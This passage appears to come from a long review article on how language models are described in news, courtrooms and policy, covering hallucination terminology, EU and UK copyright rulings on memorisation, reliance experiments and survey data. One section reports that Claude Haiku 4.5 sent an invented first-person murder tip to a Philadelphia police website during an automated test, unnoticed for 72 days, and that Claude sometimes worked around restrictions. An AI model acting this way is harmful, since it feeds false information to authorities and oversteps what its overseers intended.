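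The proposed replacements also have problems. "Unsupported output" includes some true answers, such as a lucky guess at a scientist's birthday, and excludes some false ones, such as a chatbot's faithful repetition of a false web page. "Bullshit" is a better description of a model that developers have rewarded for guessing than of one they have trained to abstain. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also found that models' token probabilities contain useful information about which of their answers are wrong, which is some evidence against the idea that truth makes no difference to what they produce.

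The best evidence against using the term "hallucination" is that only about half of the respondents in the Searchlight survey understood it. Some thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, which is roughly what the word means when applied to a person. Readers might not understand "unsupported output" any better, since it is also jargon. A journalist who writes that a chatbot "invented a court case" avoids jargon and tells readers what kind of thing to check. It is unknown whether the choice of word changes how often people check.

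### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms.

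In the tip, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the website had no description of the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and published its report on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

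Suppose three reporters each accept one of the expert accounts and have one sentence for the story. They might write:

- **Autocomplete:** "A program that produces likely text filled in a police form with the sort of thing people write on such forms."
- **World-model:** "Claude recognised an appeal for information about a murder, worked out what the form was for, and sent in a made-up sighting."
- **Filtered-sampling:** "A model produced a typical witness statement, and nothing in Anthropic's test stopped it from reaching a police website."

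| | The model's action | The test set-up | The delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Partly (it fills in the form but doesn't send it) | Missing | Missing |
| World-model | Prominent | Missing | Missing |
| Filtered-sampling | In the background | Prominent | Missing |

The sentence describing the model as autocomplete explains the oddities in the text well. Witnesses often mention someone "matching the description", so a model that predicts likely words could write that phrase on a tip form even when there is no description to match. But the sentence leaves out that the model submitted the text, which did no harm until then.

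The world-model sentence puts the action first. The model plausibly represented what the page was for, since it wrote something suitable for the form, but we can't establish this from the tip alone. Readers may also infer "meant to deceive the police" from "worked out what the form was for". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the task it had set makes it believable.

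The filtered-sampling sentence leads readers to ask about safeguards. It applies the filtered-sampling account a little loosely, because instructions and monitoring are controls around a model, not part of how it picks its words. It may also make the model's behaviour seem less strange than it was. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to send the police a false sighting, and post-training is supposed to give a model that kind of judgement.

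The delay is missing from all three accounts because it concerns the company's monitoring rather than how language models produce text. A reporter would have to add it whichever account they accepted.

### How news outlets wrote the story

Many outlets made the model the subject of the sentence. A subheading in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) includes the words "the AI model wrote on a tip form". In *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, Viviani (2026) wrote that the model "posed as someone with information". CBS News used less human-like wording in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), where a model "generated" the tip.

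"Posed" fairly describes the effect, since the tip was in the first person and claimed to come from a witness. The police had used similar language, complaining of fabricated information presented "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, went further and compared the model to "an unscrupulous prankster", which implies a motive without evidence of one.

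Stories that describe a language model in human-like terms can still report what the company did. Landymore's article, one of the most human-like, gives the dates on which Anthropic found the tip and told the police, and quotes the police complaint about the delay.

The AP's story, which Fortune ran as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), uses plain verbs such as "submitted" and "filled out", which fit the AP's own style advice. It explains that the model was performing example tasks on random web pages, and it reports that the tip dates from July and that the police first heard of it in October. But Fortune's version leaves out the police's complaint about the delay, the date Anthropic noticed the tip, and the gap in the model's instructions.

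The story includes Anthropic's general remark that most of the incidents in its report involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. Readers would probably apply this to the tip, although the instructions did not forbid using forms and Anthropic explained the tip differently. A story can therefore avoid human-like language and still mislead readers about what happened.

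The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) mentions the delay in its opening sentence, which is unusual and useful. But it says the authorities criticised Anthropic for "taking two months to report the incident", which sounds as if the company knew for that whole time. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine or ten to tell the police. Failing to notice an incident is a different fault from keeping quiet about it, and a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would fix only the second.

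Anthropic also describes the model as the actor, both in the title of *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and in one of the report's categories, "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". This wording is accurate, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, whose own instructions and monitoring had gaps. To Anthropic's credit, the report discloses the gap in the instructions.

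A journalist can state all three facts in one sentence that readers can understand without any theory of language models: "In an Anthropic test whose instructions did not forbid submitting forms, an AI model sent Philadelphia police an invented murder tip, and the company took ten weeks to notice."

### What a five-minute video can change

Comparing news stories can't show how they affect readers. The closest causal evidence comes from two experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In the first, run in November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI or computer science were randomly assigned to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third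 presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction, ending and basic explanation of how models learn from data, and their graphics were similar.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The table shows the average ratings.

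| | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The researchers don't give standardised effect sizes, but their confidence intervals imply differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first and last rows, a small to medium effect. The result held when they left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers drew conclusions beyond what the video told them. Viewers were still far from believing that a chatbot has feelings, since 2.15 is close to the bottom of the scale.

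The machine and tool videos did not reduce these ratings, perhaps because people who saw no video already gave low ratings for everything except cognitive abilities. But the machine video made people feel more positive about language models (4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15, compared with 4.70). This suggests that describing language models in mechanical terms may not make the public warier.

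People who watched the companion video saw the models as more human-like but trusted their output less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

### Did the videos change which answers people accepted?

The second experiment, in August 2025, repeated the videos with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. It also tested reliance by having participants answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the area has a complete ban on diving.

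The video made almost no difference to how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video (p = .49). A message can therefore change what people think a language model is without changing how often they agree with it.

The machine video did make people react more strongly to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement was 85% when Theta's response was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. The odds of agreeing with a contradictory response, relative to a consistent one, were 44% lower with the machine video than with no video (p = .004).

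The experiment made contradictory responses correct exactly as often as consistent ones, so rejecting them could not help people find the right answers. The result therefore shows that people were more sensitive to a warning sign, not that they were better at judging when to rely on a response. This sensitivity is still encouraging, because a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer. Outside the laboratory, contradictory answers are presumably wrong more often, so the same habit would be more useful.

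Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and suggest that many participants already held mistaken beliefs that matched Theta's wrong answers. A video can't give people the knowledge they need to spot such errors.

### Can a video stand in for the news?

The companion video was a much stronger message than most news stories, so a single story probably has a smaller effect. The video presented language models as potential social partners for several minutes, whereas readers of a headline about the false tip learn only that a model "submitted" something. Participants couldn't skip ahead, had to write down something they had learned, and answered the questions in the same sitting. Most people give a headline a few seconds and may not think about the subject again for days.

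Unlike the video, the news reaches people repeatedly. Someone may read hundreds of stories that describe AI systems as acting, wanting and deciding, and the effects could add up. They could also cancel out, because the same reader sees AI described as a parrot, a database and a rogue agent, by sources they trust to different degrees. An experiment with one message can't show whether repeated effects add up or cancel out.

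The videos also differed in their overall message, so they can't show the effect of a single verb. A better test would give randomly chosen readers different versions of the story about the false tip. Some versions would say the model "posed" as a witness and others that it "generated" a tip, and half of each would include the test instructions and the date Anthropic noticed. Researchers could then ask readers who was at fault and what the model might do next. The extra facts might well matter more than the verb.

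Using a language model seems to weaken the effect of such messages. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated the cognitive capacities of systems like Theta before answering the eight questions gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave them 5.41. Among people who watched the tool video, the ratings were 5.33 before the questions and 4.79 after. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, so everyday use of a better chatbot might not have the same effect. But if it does, news coverage should most influence people who have never used a chatbot and have little other information about them.

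## How do these accounts enter law and policy?

Judges and legislators sometimes have to decide what a language model is before they can say what the law requires. For instance, a court may have to decide whether a model "contains" a song, and someone who thinks of the model as a database will answer differently from someone who thinks it has only learned patterns. But rulings and speeches also include descriptions of the technology that don't affect the outcome. A simple way to test whether a description mattered is to ask whether a rival description would have led to a different outcome.

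### Does a trained model contain copies?

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than 100 pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most are about the copies developers make for training, and a growing number are about outputs that resemble a protected work. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to the model itself.

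If a model is legally a copy of a copyrighted work, anyone who distributes the model also distributes a copy of that work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) warns that courts could then order developers to stop distributing the model, or even to destroy it. The legal risk might be greater for models that anyone can download than for those that stay on a company's servers.

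Two European courts took up the issue within a week of each other. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple requests. According to translated passages published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters and said that the details of how memorisation works "can remain open". Another law firm, CMS, reports that the judges considered it enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics, even if the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

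This kind of storage can be described in terms of token probabilities. According to a passage quoted in a summary on the legal news service Mondaq, these probabilities were "often close to 100%" for memorised lyrics. Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token the same probability. By the chain rule from the first section, the chance that it produces the whole lyric in one attempt is that probability raised to the power of 200.

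| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole lyric in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 95% | 1 in 28,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 50% | roughly 1 in 10⁶⁰ |

A model that had learned only the general patterns of German pop songs would not come close to the top row. If a model produces the lyric every few attempts, training must have made that particular text very probable, even though the words aren't stored in any single place in the network.

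The court's view of how the model works decided this part of the case. If the judges had believed that the model kept only general patterns, they could not have found a copy of the lyrics inside it, although GEMA might still have won over the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies. But the court's view is compatible with all three expert accounts. A good autocomplete program will memorise a text that appears often enough in its training data, and so will a network that also contains a model of the world. The finding contradicts the cruder view that a model never retains any particular work from its training data.

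It also mattered for OpenAI's main defence. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them by computer to find patterns. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted this exception for copies made while preparing training data but refused to extend it to lyrics that stay in the model. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

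### Why the English court decided differently

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that the model's weights store no copies and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

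The two courts were answering different questions, so this ruling does not directly contradict the one in Munich. According to AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not claim at trial that the model was a copy or stored copies. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty had also dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright argument relied on a section of English law about imported goods, under which an article counts as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covers a model whose training involved unlawful copying, whether or not the weights store any of the pictures. The judge disagreed, holding that an article has to be a copy to count as an infringing copy.

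The technical description of the weights therefore matters only if the judge's reading of the statute is right and Getty's is wrong. In that case, evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised some of Getty's photographs could have changed the result. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

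### Six melodies and 176 prompts

On 31 July 2026 the Munich judges applied their reasoning to music, in a case GEMA had brought against Suno, an American company whose program turns short text prompts into songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained only the lyrics, a style and the title, but the output still had the original melody. The court concluded that the melody must have come from the model, because the same words could be set to entirely different music.

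Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim concerned six works. The arithmetic supports the court's reply, because Suno had trained on millions of recordings, and a model that could hold only 0.1% of them could still hold more than a thousand songs.

GEMA had repeated each prompt between four and 176 times, and Suno said this provoked the result. The judges disagreed, since repeating a prompt leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Repetition does give coincidence more chances, but if an unmemorised melody had a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any attempt, 176 attempts would raise that only to about one in 5,700. The repetition did count against one of GEMA's claims, because a user who may need 176 attempts can't get the work at a time of their choosing, as that claim required.

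The court compares the model to a JPEG file, which scatters the information about a picture, and to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound. These comparisons are mostly illustration, since the argument that the melody had to come from somewhere would have led to the same result without them. An MP3 also plays the same song every time, which Suno's program did not, but the court said that something can be a copy without repeatable playback.

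According to Conventus Law, the court went further, adding that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. A developer's right to train could then depend on whether memorisation can be prevented, which is still an open technical question. Suno can appeal the ruling.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik criticises the earlier OpenAI ruling for treating incidental memorisation as copying. He thinks this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the purpose of the text and data mining exception. His second objection is more serious, because copyright law does not usually excuse a copy for being accidental. If every large model memorises something, an exception that no longer applies once a model has memorised one song will protect hardly any developer.

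Courts in the United States had not yet decided whether a model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper predict that judges will find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The same model could then contain a copy of one song and not of another. In the table above, someone would need seven or eight attempts on average to get the lyric with 99% probabilities and 28,500 to get the one with 95%, and a judge would have to set a cutoff somewhere between those numbers. It is also unclear whether a filter that blocked lyrics would remove the copy, since the model's weights would not change. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

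### A singer, some dolphins and a web search

Retrieval raises a separate question, because a chatbot that searches the web does look something up. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his view of a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he separates training the model from fetching an article to answer a question. Publishers' rights in this case cover the "online use" of their articles, and he concludes that this includes retrieval but not training. He also finds no sign that Google had trained its models on these articles.

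This technical distinction determines which of the publisher's complaints can go forward. A judge who thought of the whole chatbot as one database would have had no reason to make that distinction.

According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), retrieval breaks the rules if the chatbot gets round a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that nobody needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts in the article. The publisher's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise it, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and the worries of critics, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the example probably did not meet the test. It would be hard to show that the summary had copied the article's telling when so much of the summary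 was not in the article.

By contrast, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release on the case, describes language models as networks able to "understand" language, with the word in quotation marks. Advocate General Szpunar's advice does not depend on whether they do. The judges have not yet ruled and need not follow his opinion.

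### What does a reasonable reader know about chatbots?

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. It summarised the complaint well when he pasted in parts of the text. When he gave it only a web link, it responded that it could not open links, then described a complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before the case reached a jury.

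A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* decided that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. OpenAI's terms and the chat window warned of mistakes, ChatGPT had said it could not read the document, and Riehl had seen it invent things before.

This reader needs to know only that chatbots make things up, not why. The Searchlight survey suggests that many real people don't know even that. But the judge was considering one conversation with a user who had received unusually clear warnings, so the survey does not show that she was wrong about him. It is a stronger reason not to extend her reasoning to every user who has seen a brief disclaimer.

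The judge gave two further reasons for ruling for OpenAI, each sufficient without the point about the reasonable reader. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had lost nothing. OpenAI would therefore have won even if Riehl had believed that ChatGPT copied its answers from court records.

A harder case would involve readers who believed a false statement and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI-written search summaries that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A summary at the top of a search page also looks more like a looked-up fact than a chatbot's reply does, so people's beliefs about how it was produced could matter more.

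The question of fault may also come to depend on how language models work. The Georgia judge did not accept that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. That position is easiest to defend if no developer can prevent invented facts. But Kalai and colleagues argue that models can learn to abstain from answering, and a future claimant could cite such training as something specific that a careful developer could have done. The claimant would still have to show that such training would have prevented the false statement.

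### What the EU expects of human overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on people to catch mistakes in what it calls high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, assessing credit or deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
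- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it

Article 4 also applies to ordinary uses of AI. Its original version, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy" for the job.

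Neither article names an account of how AI works. Article 14 requires knowledge of what a system can do and where it fails, which is closer to what the better-informed drivers learned about their cruise control than to an explanation of next-word prediction. The main ideas of Article 14 were in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. That draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final law says "properly understand" the "relevant" ones. The change was sensible because nobody fully understands a large neural network.

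It is still hard to do without some knowledge of how the model works. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to rank applicants and reads the reasons it gives. The arithmetic example from earlier, in which Claude described a method it had not used, suggests that those reasons may not be why an applicant came last. A recruiter who takes them as a record of the decision would misinterpret the output, however carefully she reads. She could learn more by changing one detail, such as the applicant's name or age, and running the ranking again.

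The bigger assumption is that people who understand a system will oversee it better. That is plausible, but in Rismani and colleagues' experiment a longer explanation of a writing assistant did not help people catch its errors. Article 14 also requires controls for overriding and stopping the system, so it doesn't rely on understanding alone. But a recruiter who has all five abilities may still use none of them when there are 400 applications to review in one afternoon.

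In 2026, lawmakers amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. They also loosened Article 4, which the Commission had wanted to turn into a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. The stated reasons were that technical standards were not ready and that the rules burdened companies. People who hold any of the four accounts could accept or reject those reasons.

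### Does "just autocomplete" lead people to neglect AI policy?

*The left is missing out on AI*, a 2026 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that many people on the American left have neglected the question of how to govern language models because they accept the autocomplete account and dismiss the models as overhyped text predictors. If a system can't do much, there is little point in planning for the jobs it might replace or the power it might give its owners.

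Salvaggio links to the essay in his defence of the parrot image and asks whether better products vindicate "the AI project". He replies that criticism never depended on the systems being useless, and that people can discuss what models should not do "without denying what they *can* do". He worries mainly about institutions. A town might use AI-written code to schedule its rubbish collection and find out later that the program sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet it deletes every night. A retiree wrongly denied benefits by an automated system would have to get the mistake corrected. He also argues that easy access to code encourages officials to treat every social problem as a programming problem.

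The two essays disagree less about policy than about how dismissive language affects people. Salvaggio is right that people can think of a model as a parrot without ignoring it. The 2021 parrots paper called attention to energy use, bias and accountability, all of which are subjects for legislation. But the Transformer essay has a point that how people describe models affects which laws they think of. A legislator who believes that a language model can only remix old text has good reasons to regulate data centres and chatbots that give medical advice, but no reason to prepare for a model that finds new ways to break into a hospital's computers. On that subject, belief in the autocomplete account could determine the policy, and the policy would be bad, because these systems can now solve open problems in mathematics.

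Neither essay shows that the account causes the neglect. People may call AI "autocomplete" because they already distrust technology companies, or because they want to spend their time on other causes. To test for a causal effect, an experiment would have to change what people think a language model does and then measure which policies they support. The video experiments described in the previous section changed what people thought, but measured trust and reliance, not political views.

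Other proposals try to avoid the dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast. They expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change, and recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. These recommendations do not depend on any of the four accounts being true. A hospital that patches its software and keeps offline backups is safer whether the attacker's model reasons, remixes old text or is only a tool for a human criminal.

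They do rely on a judgement about what AI can do, including that it performs much better on tasks where someone can check the result than on open-ended ones. That judgement fits the filtered-sampling account, but it is an observation about performance and could be right even if the account were wrong. How much to spend on resilience, and how soon, still depends on how capable one expects the systems to become.

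### Knowledge of AI and support for regulation

If dismissing AI leads to neglect, people who know what it can do should support regulation more strongly. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, offers some evidence. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute published the results. The institute had an interest in finding public support for strict limits on advanced AI, because it campaigns for them. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that this can be done safely.

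The survey asked people how much they knew about AI, from "no knowledge" to "expert/professional level". It also tested their knowledge by asking whether AI already has each of 16 abilities, will have it within some number of years, or never will. Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate text. Slightly under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

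Respondents then read descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI and said whether and how companies should develop them. The table shows some answers about superhuman AI.

| | High score (12–16 correct) | Moderate score (8–11) | Low score (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Never develop it, or only once it is confirmed safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Develop it as a normal business, or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
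| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. With about 300 low scorers and 480 high scorers, the margins of error are around six and five points respectively. The published figures for expert-level AI are less reliable, because those for high scorers add up to 109%.

People who called themselves experts answered more like the low scorers. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Thirty-six per cent of self-described experts and 31% of low scorers thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 23% of all respondents. Most people who did well on the quiz were modest about their knowledge, and 45% of them claimed only a basic understanding.

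One explanation is that people who overrate their knowledge also overrate their ability to control the technology. But some self-described experts may work in the industry and have money at stake, or may just like AI. Others may have clicked through the online survey without paying attention, claiming expertise, failing the quiz and agreeing with whatever appeared on the screen. The answers of people who said they work in AI show signs of this. Just over half supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

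The link between knowledge and support for regulation comes partly from the choice of quiz questions. Two of the abilities on the quiz, deceiving people and resisting shutdown, are also common reasons for wanting regulation. Someone who had read about the dangers of AI would do better on those questions and would probably also want stricter rules. A fairer test would leave such questions out of the score and check whether the link remains.

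High scorers also tended to be older and better educated. Nearly half were 55 or older and just over half had a college degree, while more than a third of low scorers were under 35 and 78% had no degree. The report doesn't adjust for these differences, so age or education could account for some of the gap. The descriptions people read before answering may also have affected their answers. For superhuman AI, they read that critics warn of "extreme risks" and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks.

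Even a perfect version of this survey would not test whether the autocomplete account makes people neglect AI. Its questions are about what AI can do, so someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers could get a high score. A low score may come from overestimating AI as well as underestimating it, because the survey counted both the belief that AI already has genuine emotions and the belief that it can't deceive anyone as mistakes.

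Much less is known about what legislators think language models are than about what the public thinks. Jake Auchincloss's remark about word prediction shows which account one congressman used in 2023, but not whether it affected his votes. No study seems to have measured what legislators think a language model is and compared this with the laws they support. The nearest work is probably *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy. Legislators' offices followed links to further material about as often when the email contained a story as when it contained expert information. But following a link is weak evidence of what influences legislation, and the emails did not compare different accounts of how AI works.

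## What helps people rely on chatbots appropriately?

A warning beside a chatbot's answer can change a user's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong (p in the checking rule). A link to a source makes the answer easier to check. Courses try to improve people's general understanding of chatbots, in the hope that this will make their estimates more accurate.

Making people rely on a chatbot less is fairly easy, but getting them to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones is harder. People commonly make both mistakes, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of ChatGPT use during quizzes, students wrongly stuck to their own answers more often than they wrongly followed the chatbot's.

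### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

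One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where the person already agreed with the advice.

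| | Followed advice that would have helped | Ignored advice that would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both reduced overreliance. They may also have increased underreliance, although those differences could be due to chance (p = .1 and .2).

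Only the disclaimer seemed to improve both, and the evidence for it is thin. Neither improvement was statistically significant by itself, but a ratio that combined them improved significantly (p = .04). The researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and about two would fall below .05 by chance alone. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio for the jars. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues accept that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

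Making people generally more suspicious of a chatbot is less worthwhile the more often the chatbot is right. Suppose highlighting has the effects in the table, and someone disagrees with a chatbot 100 times. If the chatbot's advice would help in 50 of those cases, highlighting makes the person miss seven good pieces of advice and avoid nine bad ones. If it would help in 90 cases, the person misses about 13 good pieces of advice and avoids about two bad ones.

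Leaving the answer unstated had another drawback. With the jars, people had to finish the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. The share of good advice that had any influence on their estimates fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

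### "I'm not sure, but..."

An older experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), had more encouraging results. Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave in July 2023. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

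People who saw no hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones, though the second increase was not significant. The next table shows participants' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, from an exploratory analysis.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
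| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges reduced overreliance while raising underreliance only slightly. Impersonal hedges also reduced overreliance, but people missed more right answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did worse than people without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web.

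The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges could still help because they prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without one. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, so people who doubted the advice could only fall back on their own first answer. This difference may be why doubt was more useful in the medical experiment.

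Hedges should work better when they match the model's real confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues found. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". Most people will therefore probably believe a guess if the chatbot adds "I'm sure" to it.

### Source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each after seeing a response from an invented chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

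The first two columns below show how often people agreed with the chatbot. The last two show how many questions people would get right overall if they reacted to the chatbot's answers in the same way and it were right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column is an extrapolation.

| | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
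|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

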